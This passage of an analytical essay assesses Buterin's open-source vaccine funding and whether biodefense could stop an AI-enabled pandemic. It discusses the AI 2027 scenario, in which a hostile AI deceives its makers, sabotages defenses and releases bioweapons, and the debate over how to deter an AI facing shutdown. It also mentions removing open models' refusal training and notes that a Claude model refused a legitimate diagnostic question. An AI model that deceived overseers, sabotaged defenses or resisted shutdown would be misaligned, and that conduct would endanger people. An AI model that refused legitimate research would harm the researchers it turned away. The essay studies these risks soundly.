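The nasal vaccines Buterin wants are also hard to develop. *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* (Bastian, 2026) describes early results for one from the American company CastleVax. The trial's 35 participants received the vaccine through the nose, by injection or both ways, or got a placebo. Those who took it through the nose showed some signs of immunity there, but a higher dose didn't produce more, and the trial was too small to measure the immune response reliably. Publishing vaccine recipes openly won't solve this problem until someone develops a nasal vaccine that works.

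### PopVax: what PVX-001 is and who paid for it

Sankaran is a computer scientist with little training in biology. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, led him to believe that machine learning was the future of medicine, and he founded PopVax in late 2021. The company now has more than 100 people and its own small factory in Hyderabad. It designed its first vaccine candidate, PVX-001, to protect against future Covid variants.

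PVX-001's design relies on the fact that the body responds more strongly to many copies of a protein packed onto a ball than to the same protein on its own. Gardasil, the vaccine against human papillomavirus, uses such balls, called virus-like particles. They are hard to make, and Sankaran writes that one version of Gardasil takes as long as four years to produce. With PVX-001, the body makes the particles instead. The vaccine's mRNA causes human cells to make a protein that assembles itself into a particle displaying the part of the Covid virus that attaches to human cells.

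In mice, this produced neutralizing antibody levels more than 50 times those from the same viral protein without the particle, and more than 20 times those from the mRNA sequence of an approved vaccine. The mice also made antibodies that neutralized the Gamma, Lambda and first Omicron variants. That is a reasonable test of breadth, since the vaccine was based on the original strain and all three variants appeared later. But these are the company's own results, and vaccines often do better in mice than in people.

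Live Bitcoin News overstates AI's role by calling the vaccine AI-built. Machine learning helped design the protein, but virus-like particles are an older idea, and PopVax also had to develop a lipid (a fatty molecule) to carry the mRNA, a formulation that keeps in a refrigerator, and a production process. Without a public comparison of designs made with and without AI, outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to the mouse results.

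PopVax says Balvi and the Gates Foundation together contributed $20 million to its Covid vaccine, but doesn't say how much each gave. Two of the foundation's grants are on public record, one of $100,000 (Gates Foundation, *PopVax Private Limited*, 2021) and one of $1.15 million (a Gates Foundation page of the same title, 2023). If the foundation gave nothing else toward the vaccine, Balvi paid at least $18.75 million, which would be Balvi's largest known grant. Balvi was probably the main funder, though this is a guess, since the foundation may well have given more.

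### How far the trial has got

The US government was supposed to run the first human trial of PopVax's vaccine. In November 2024, PopVax announced that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had selected the vaccine for Project NextGen, a federal program for better Covid vaccines (press release in The Week, 2024). BioSpectrum India reported that the trial was expected to start in the second quarter of 2025. According to Bastian, the incoming US administration apparently canceled the funding, and PopVax went ahead in Australia (trial registration number ACTRN12626000891325).

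The first two volunteers received injections in Melbourne on August 31, 2026. By October 6, the latest date for which Sankaran gives figures, 14 of the planned 36 healthy adults had received a dose, and none had had a serious adverse event. PopVax does not appear to have published any results on immunity in humans by early December.

Fourteen people are too few to establish much about safety. With no serious events among 14, the true rate could still be as high as 19% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If all 36 receive the vaccine without a serious event, that limit drops to 8%. This uncertainty is normal for a Phase I trial, which is meant to catch common and severe problems before more people take the vaccine. Showing that PVX-001 prevents illness would take a far larger trial.

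PopVax took almost five years to get from its founding to a first injection, though it can now make a batch in a week. Part of that time went into building a platform that the next vaccine can reuse, and there was less urgency than in 2020. Still, the trial started more than a year later than planned. The funding was canceled for reasons unrelated to whether the design was open or closed.

PVX-001 also doesn't meet Buterin's goal of a vaccine without needles. PopVax is separately developing a flu vaccine that people could give themselves with a skin patch. India Med Today reported that PopVax and the German company LTS Lohmann won a $2 million US government prize for it. That vaccine hasn't reached human trials.

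### What is open, and what is not

A developer can publish some parts of a vaccine and withhold others, and the sequence alone isn't enough to make a copy. In 2021, Stanford scientists posted the mRNA sequence of Moderna's Covid vaccine online, as Futurism's *Make It Free* describes. A manufacturer would still have needed the lipids, the production process and legal permission.

| Part | RaDVaC's peptide vaccines | PVX-001 in December 2026 |
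| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | Public | Due after Phase I |
| Formulation | Public | Due after Phase I, presumably with the company's own lipid |
| Production process | Public, as a protocol | Due after Phase I |
| Data | No controlled trial to report | Some mouse results and an early safety count |
| Legal permission | Public instructions that others may follow | A promise not to enforce patents, for one group of viruses |

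PopVax has therefore committed to making PVX-001 open source, but others can't yet copy it. Bastian quotes PopVax's plan to release "design and manufacturing information" after Phase I and not to enforce its intellectual property against anyone who uses it for betacoronavirus vaccines. The promise would cover a new virus in that group, which includes the viruses behind Covid, SARS and MERS, but not pandemic influenza.

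PopVax keeps its rights everywhere else. KnowMade's *Emerging Therapeutic mRNA Innovators Revealed by Patent Monitoring* describes a growing set of patents on delivery, mRNA constructs and vaccines with several targets. A manufacturer that wanted to use the platform against a new flu virus would need PopVax's consent, which is the kind of central control that Buterin wants to avoid. PopVax also can't waive patents that other firms hold.

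### Trust, local manufacture and revenue

Buterin argues that secrecy has reduced public trust in vaccines. PopVax made a similar case in November 2024 at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. The abstract of its talk, *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives* (2024), presents "radically greater transparency" alongside a warning about vaccine hesitancy.

The argument is plausible for scientists and regulators, who can read a protocol and find mistakes in it. Most other people would still have to trust those experts. Distrust of mRNA vaccines continued after the Stanford team posted Moderna's sequence, though this is a weak test because few people knew about the posting and the rest of the process stayed private. A public recipe also can't prove that a particular vial matches it. Independent laboratories would have to test samples from each batch, and someone would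 have to pay them.

The case for local manufacture is stronger. In his March 2026 post about PopVax, as Live Bitcoin News paraphrases it, Buterin argued that open vaccines let the whole world take part in making them. Published information has already helped in India, where a research center in Hyderabad designed an mRNA vaccine with Moderna's as a reference, according to Shaastra's *It's not just vaccine*. But the only mRNA vaccine with Indian approval at the time of that article came from Gennova, which had licensed technology from the American company HDT Bio. So local production can happen without open source if the technology's owner agrees. Openness matters most when the owner refuses, charges too much or takes months to negotiate.

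Open-sourcing a vaccine doesn't provide a factory to make it. In Buterin's story set in 2042, medical facilities everywhere make vaccines with ordinary equipment. RaDVaC's peptide vaccines come closer to this than PopVax's PVX-001, which needs a specialized plant with trained staff. But PVX-001 has better evidence behind it, while nobody has shown that RaDVaC's vaccines protect anyone.

PopVax is not yet evidence for Buterin's claim that Balvi grantees are building successful businesses on open source. It lists about $33.5 million in funding, of which $26 million came from grants and prizes. The rest is investment, led by the philanthropic fund Good Ventures. PopVax has no licensed product, and it expects to earn its revenue by winning US approval for new medicines. Its open Covid vaccine is more like a donor-funded demonstration of a platform that the company hopes to make money from through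 other products. This may be a good model, but it depends on keeping those products closed.

### Vaccines as a public good

Buterin concedes much of this in the 2025 essay. He argues that d/acc tries to remove central points of control and that many businesses make their money from those points, so open projects that benefit everyone will often need outside support. He wants to provide it without relying on central planners or on insiders who reward whatever sounds good.

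His best-known proposal is quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, provided the pool is large enough, whereas a single $100 donation gets it only $100. The formula favors projects with many donors, and Buterin accepts the criticism that it can become a popularity contest. A vaccine ingredient known only to specialists would get little funding.

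Buterin's newer idea, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a given result, and by how much. Each juror sees a small random sample of comparisons. Competing AI models fill in the rest, and the system combines the models that best match the jurors' answers. The method suits vaccines less well than software, where people can trace which program relies on which, because a vaccine trial needs millions of dollars before anyone knows whether the product deserves credit.

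Sankaran got funding for PVX-001 in a more familiar way, by talking to Buterin and the Balvi team and convincing them. This was quick and made a risky bet possible, but it left the decision with a few people, as ordinary philanthropy does.

Governments can spend far more than philanthropists. Battelle's *HHS Announces Over $500M in Project NextGen Awards* (2023) puts Project NextGen at $5 billion, about 26 times the total CryptoRelief sent Buterin for his Covid work. PopVax relied on such a program for trial funding, but a change of government apparently ended that funding, and philanthropic money kept the vaccine in development. This is decent evidence for having several independent funders, though it doesn't show that philanthropy could replace the program.

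Other funders are paying for parts of the same work. *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* describes CEPI's funding for an Indian RNA vaccine that needs no freezer. Good Ventures' *Vaccine Formulation Institute* (2025) records $5.7 million for open-access adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response. South Korea's government is financing an mRNA vaccine to make the country self-sufficient, Bastian reports. These sums can get a candidate into early trials, but large trials and spare factory capacity cost much more, and there is little profit in either before a pandemic begins.

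### Could open vaccine research help an attacker?

Publishing biological methods could help people who want to cause harm, but following the recipe for either of the two Balvi vaccines would produce a vaccine, not a pathogen. PVX-001 and RaDVaC's peptide vaccines use fragments of a virus, and a fragment can't copy itself or spread from person to person.

The reply is weaker for vaccines that contain a live virus, because the skills needed to build and grow such viruses overlap more with those an attacker would want. Codagenix, another company in Project NextGen, is developing a weakened live vaccine, and CastleVax uses a live bird virus as a carrier. Designers of broad vaccines who want to stay ahead of a virus also have to study how it might escape immunity, and what they learn could be misused. Some general tools for designing and delivering biological molecules also have uses far beyond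 vaccines.

A sensible policy would therefore judge each publication by what it would teach readers, whatever its authors intended. The sequence and production process of a fragment vaccine seem safe to release, and releasing them brings most of the benefits Buterin wants. Findings about how a pathogen could become more dangerous need a security review before publication, even when they come from a vaccine project, because nobody can withdraw a method once other people have copied it. Balvi's open-source rule, as Buterin words it in 2023, makes no exception for such findings, though his softer terms for the later CryptoRelief money leave room for one.

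## Would these defenses stop an AI-enabled pandemic?

A security review of vaccine papers protects people less if an AI model can work out what the reviewers withheld. A person could use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system that had escaped human control could release one. Filters, lamps and vaccines work the same way whoever made the virus, but the attackers differ in what they need and what might deter them. A terrorist needs skill and a laboratory, and may not care what happens afterwards. An AI might have the knowledge but be unable to do the physical work, and it could wait years until it was sure of winning.

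### How AI entered Buterin's case for biodefense

The biodefense passage in *My techno-optimism* does not mention AI. Buterin attributes the danger to better bioengineering tools, and notes that a customer can already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the result within five days. Elsewhere in the essay, he treats AI and engineered disease as separate dangers. He writes that an artificial pandemic would leave parts of civilization intact to rebuild, while a hostile superintelligent AI might leave no survivors. He also suggests that a ban on extremely advanced AI research could exempt biomedical AI.

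*d/acc: one year later* lists three ways an AI might take over the world and pairs each with a field of defense. The AI could hack computers, convince people to trust it or distrust each other, or create a "super-plague", which is paired with biodefense. Buterin doesn't explain there how biodefense would stop such a plague.

The list is part of Buterin's answer to critics who expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years later, around 2031. PopVax took almost five years to reach its first injection, so that schedule leaves little time for any defense that isn't already well advanced. He therefore looked for ways to gain time.

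Buterin would consider extending legal liability beyond the users, deployers and developers of AI to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. A company with an automated laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure it. But no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and Buterin admits that liability wouldn't restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

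Buterin's stronger measure is a hardware pause. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new approval every week. He expects laptops to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can about five years after the supercomputer does it, so a pause would only postpone the danger. It would also do little to stop someone who has already downloaded a capable model, because Buterin deliberately exempts consumer hardware.

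### How much AI helps people make pathogens

Researchers measure the danger from people misusing AI by uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The evidence differs sharply between laboratory work and work on a computer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The rest had the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without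 it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Those models are now more than a year old, and they caused some of the failures. The biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe a task in which participants had to make a plan on the computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI who had requested the right materials. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a workable plan, and 12 of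 those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift.

This weakens the theory that hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, will keep novices from making weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their claim is an expert judgment rather than a measurement, and the low completion rates in both groups of the trial are still some evidence for the theory.

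AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them. This matters for the second danger, because an AI acting for itself wouldn't lose accuracy to an unskilled user, though it would still need a person or machine to do the laboratory work.

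People with intermediate skills may also be a greater concern than novices. In a January 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, argued that AI helps this group most, because beginners fail even with advice and state weapons programs need less of it. He cited a virology troubleshooting test on which experts scored 22% in their own specialties and the best model of early 2025 scored about 45%. He estimated the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2%, in line with a survey of experts. Nobody can check such an estimate against a track record, but even a 1% annual risk would justify a lot of spending on defense.

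Developers now accept part of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions. Anthropic sells these models and so has reasons to play down their dangers, which makes its admission about known weapons more convincing than its reassurance about new ones.

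There are also early signs of worrying use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) recounts five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that alarmed Anthropic, which blocked them. Their scientific background fits Moulange's view of who benefits most.

Specialized biological models are a separate concern, because researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. The developers of one of these models, Evo 2, left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and it performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. A designer also has to turn a digital sequence into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company that can screen the sequence and the customer.

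Screening could stop an attack before anyone falls ill, but neither Buterin's 2023 list of projects nor his later list of countermeasures against an AI includes it. It works well only if every supplier takes part, which probably requires a law, so it fits d/acc less well than a filter does. It also has gaps. Moulange told Wiblin that AI tools can redesign a toxin so that standard screening misses it.

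### Buterin's arithmetic

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030 and wants humans out of its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, waits until almost everyone carries them, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours.

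Buterin answered that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his fullest argument about biodefense and AI. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then. Constantly sequencing viruses in the environment would make it hard for a bioweapon to spread around the world unnoticed.

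Then he estimates how far defenses could cut transmission. Better air would reduce it fourfold, instant testing and quarantine threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the airways 1.5-fold:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin gives the total as "perhaps 10-20x" and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. Measles is a demanding test because its R0 is usually estimated at 12 to 18.

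| Assumptions | Total reduction | Average infections per measles case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three of Buterin's factors | 18-fold | 0.67 to 1.0 |
| The low end of his range | 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Cleaner air reaches only 60% of transmission | About 8-fold | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| As above, and quarantine doesn't protect people at home | About 3.3-fold | 3.6 to 5.4 |

His claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of his range. At an R0 of 18, even the full reduction leaves each case infecting one other person, so the outbreak would not shrink. The third row uses the earlier example of partial coverage, which lowers the air factor from 4 to 1.8.

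Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever transmission the others leave. But people in quarantine are usually at home with their families, where special lamps and good filters are least likely. The last row therefore assumes that 40% of transmission happens at home and that neither cleaner air nor quarantine reduces it. The two measures cut the other 60% twelvefold, to 5%, which leaves 45% of the original total. The immune boost lowers that to 30%, for an overall reduction of about 3.3-fold.

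A 3.3-fold reduction would still stop a virus with an R0 of 3, roughly that of the first strain of Covid, so the defenses can be worth having even if they can't stop measles. But all three factors are guesses. No trial has shown that cleaner air cuts infections fourfold, the instant test doesn't exist yet, and Buterin names no treatment that would provide the immune boost. He presents the numbers as an illustration and expects technology to improve on them.

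Getting the average below 1 also doesn't protect the people an attacker infects directly. If a release infects N people and each case then infects R others on average, the outbreak totals about N/(1 − R) cases. With 100,000 initial infections, that is about 300,000 cases if R is 0.67 and a million if it is 0.9. Either outbreak would be a disaster, but far smaller than the near-universal infection in *AI 2027*.

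The calculation covers only diseases that spread through the air. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Human immune systems might fail to recognize these organisms, but he doubts that mirror life could produce a sudden, complete victory. Moulange, who considers mirror organisms a threat to human survival, told Wiblin that current estimates put them at least ten years away, though some leading biologists fear that AI could bring them sooner.

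### Who would build the defenses?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the online forum LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage. He accepts much of it, writing that a friendly AI backed by a capable company could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in his story. He disagrees about who would be left to prepare the countermeasures. In his scenario, by 2028 the leading AI companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors, and the AIs that design everyone's defenses are secretly hostile.

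Such an AI could fund impressive d/acc projects and neglect the few that might stop it, without refusing to work on biodefense. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that the company could ask human experts to list the 50 best projects and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would be conclusive, because experts always disagree and most of the staff would find an innocent explanation. He conceded that the situation would be different if the entire company backed d/acc and distrusted its AI.

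They also disagreed about how big a lead a hostile AI would need to win. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind it would lose. Davidson answered that a six-month lead in software matters less because building physical infrastructure takes years, and so would a takeover. This is a good reply to the idea that the cleverest AI wins overnight, but lamps, filters and vaccine factories are also slow to build, so the extra time helps defenders only if they start early.

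Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any plan people can think of, and that if biodefense blocked the plague, it would do something else. He also noted that in the scenario every defensive technology would come from AIs allied with one another. His first argument can't be refuted, since it applies to any defense, but it doesn't make biodefense pointless, because taking away an easy method forces an attacker to use one that may be slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

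Buterin's essay already contains a similar reply. He says a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever humans did, but he argues that an AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure should deter it from attacking. Wiblin made a similar argument in the interview with Moulange, saying that if AI improves gradually, each added defense makes an attack less promising.

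Deterrence depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it waits. An AI that expects humans to shut it down or replace it soon might accept bad odds, while one that can wait could spend years weakening the defenses first. Deterring human attackers also requires finding out who was responsible, which Buterin considers nearly impossible with an engineered virus. Moulange is more hopeful and wants research on tracing pathogens to their makers. Neither Buterin's approach nor Moulange's would deter someone who wants to die in the attack.

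Buterin also sets three conditions for his defenses to save more than a small community of enthusiasts:

- local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security
- that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once
- it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist

*AI 2027* assumes that none of the three conditions holds. Much of the dispute is therefore about how concentrated power will be, and very little is about disease. Even excellent air filters would not make a city safer if the attacker could switch them off. *My response to AI 2027* says the first condition could go either way, depending on choices governments make in the next few years.

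Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, commented under Kokotajlo's post, before reading the essay, that people seldom build defenses before they need them. He wrote that Covid had led neither to an end to risky pathogen research nor to massive investment in protection. Intercept and the US government's clean-air program are partial counterexamples, but they began about six years after Covid appeared and mostly fund research. Buterin agrees that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that *AI 2027* assumes a world with far greater abilities. His argument answers the scenario, but it doesn't address the concern that a dangerous AI could arrive before those abilities reach ordinary buildings.

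### Open-weight models

The two dangers lead to opposite conclusions about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Buterin argues that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so spreading AI widely helps keep a balance of power. He adds that being open source isn't enough to justify speeding up the most advanced AI. Kokotajlo, who rejects much else in the essay, agrees that hostility to open source has become riskier.

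The same openness removes a barrier for someone who wants to make a pathogen. Moulange told Wiblin that users can undo an open model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't take the model back. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Getting around that safeguard costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing today, but he expects the cost to drop to thousands within two years.

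Restrictions on closed models hamper defenders too. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' answers to a legitimate question about laboratory diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and two open-weight models from China scored 85%. One question and one grader aren't enough to rank the models, but the result shows why a vaccine researcher might prefer an open one.

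Companies have tried to reduce this drawback. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred virology and toxicology. Because virology is central to vaccine work, Anthropic also lets biomedical organizations apply for a version with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Moulange would go further and give defenders new models before the public gets them.

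Vetted access would suit an established company such as PopVax. RaDVaC, most of whose early signatories were anonymous, would probably struggle to qualify. A private company would also be deciding who counts as a defender. Closed access may also protect less over time. Most specialized biological tools are already open, and Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that agents able to recreate the rest from published papers could undermine the remaining controls.

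For misuse by people, open release of the most capable biology models probably helps attackers more than defenders currently. An attacker with a laboratory may lack only advice, while a vaccine developer also needs volunteers, a factory and a regulator's approval. The comparison would change if clean air and fast vaccines were already widespread, because an attack using the same advice would then do less damage. Buterin's argument about the balance of power may still be right for AI in general, but he doesn't weigh it against this risk. Developers could address much of his concern by releasing open models trained without dangerous virology data, as long as that data remains expensive to put back.
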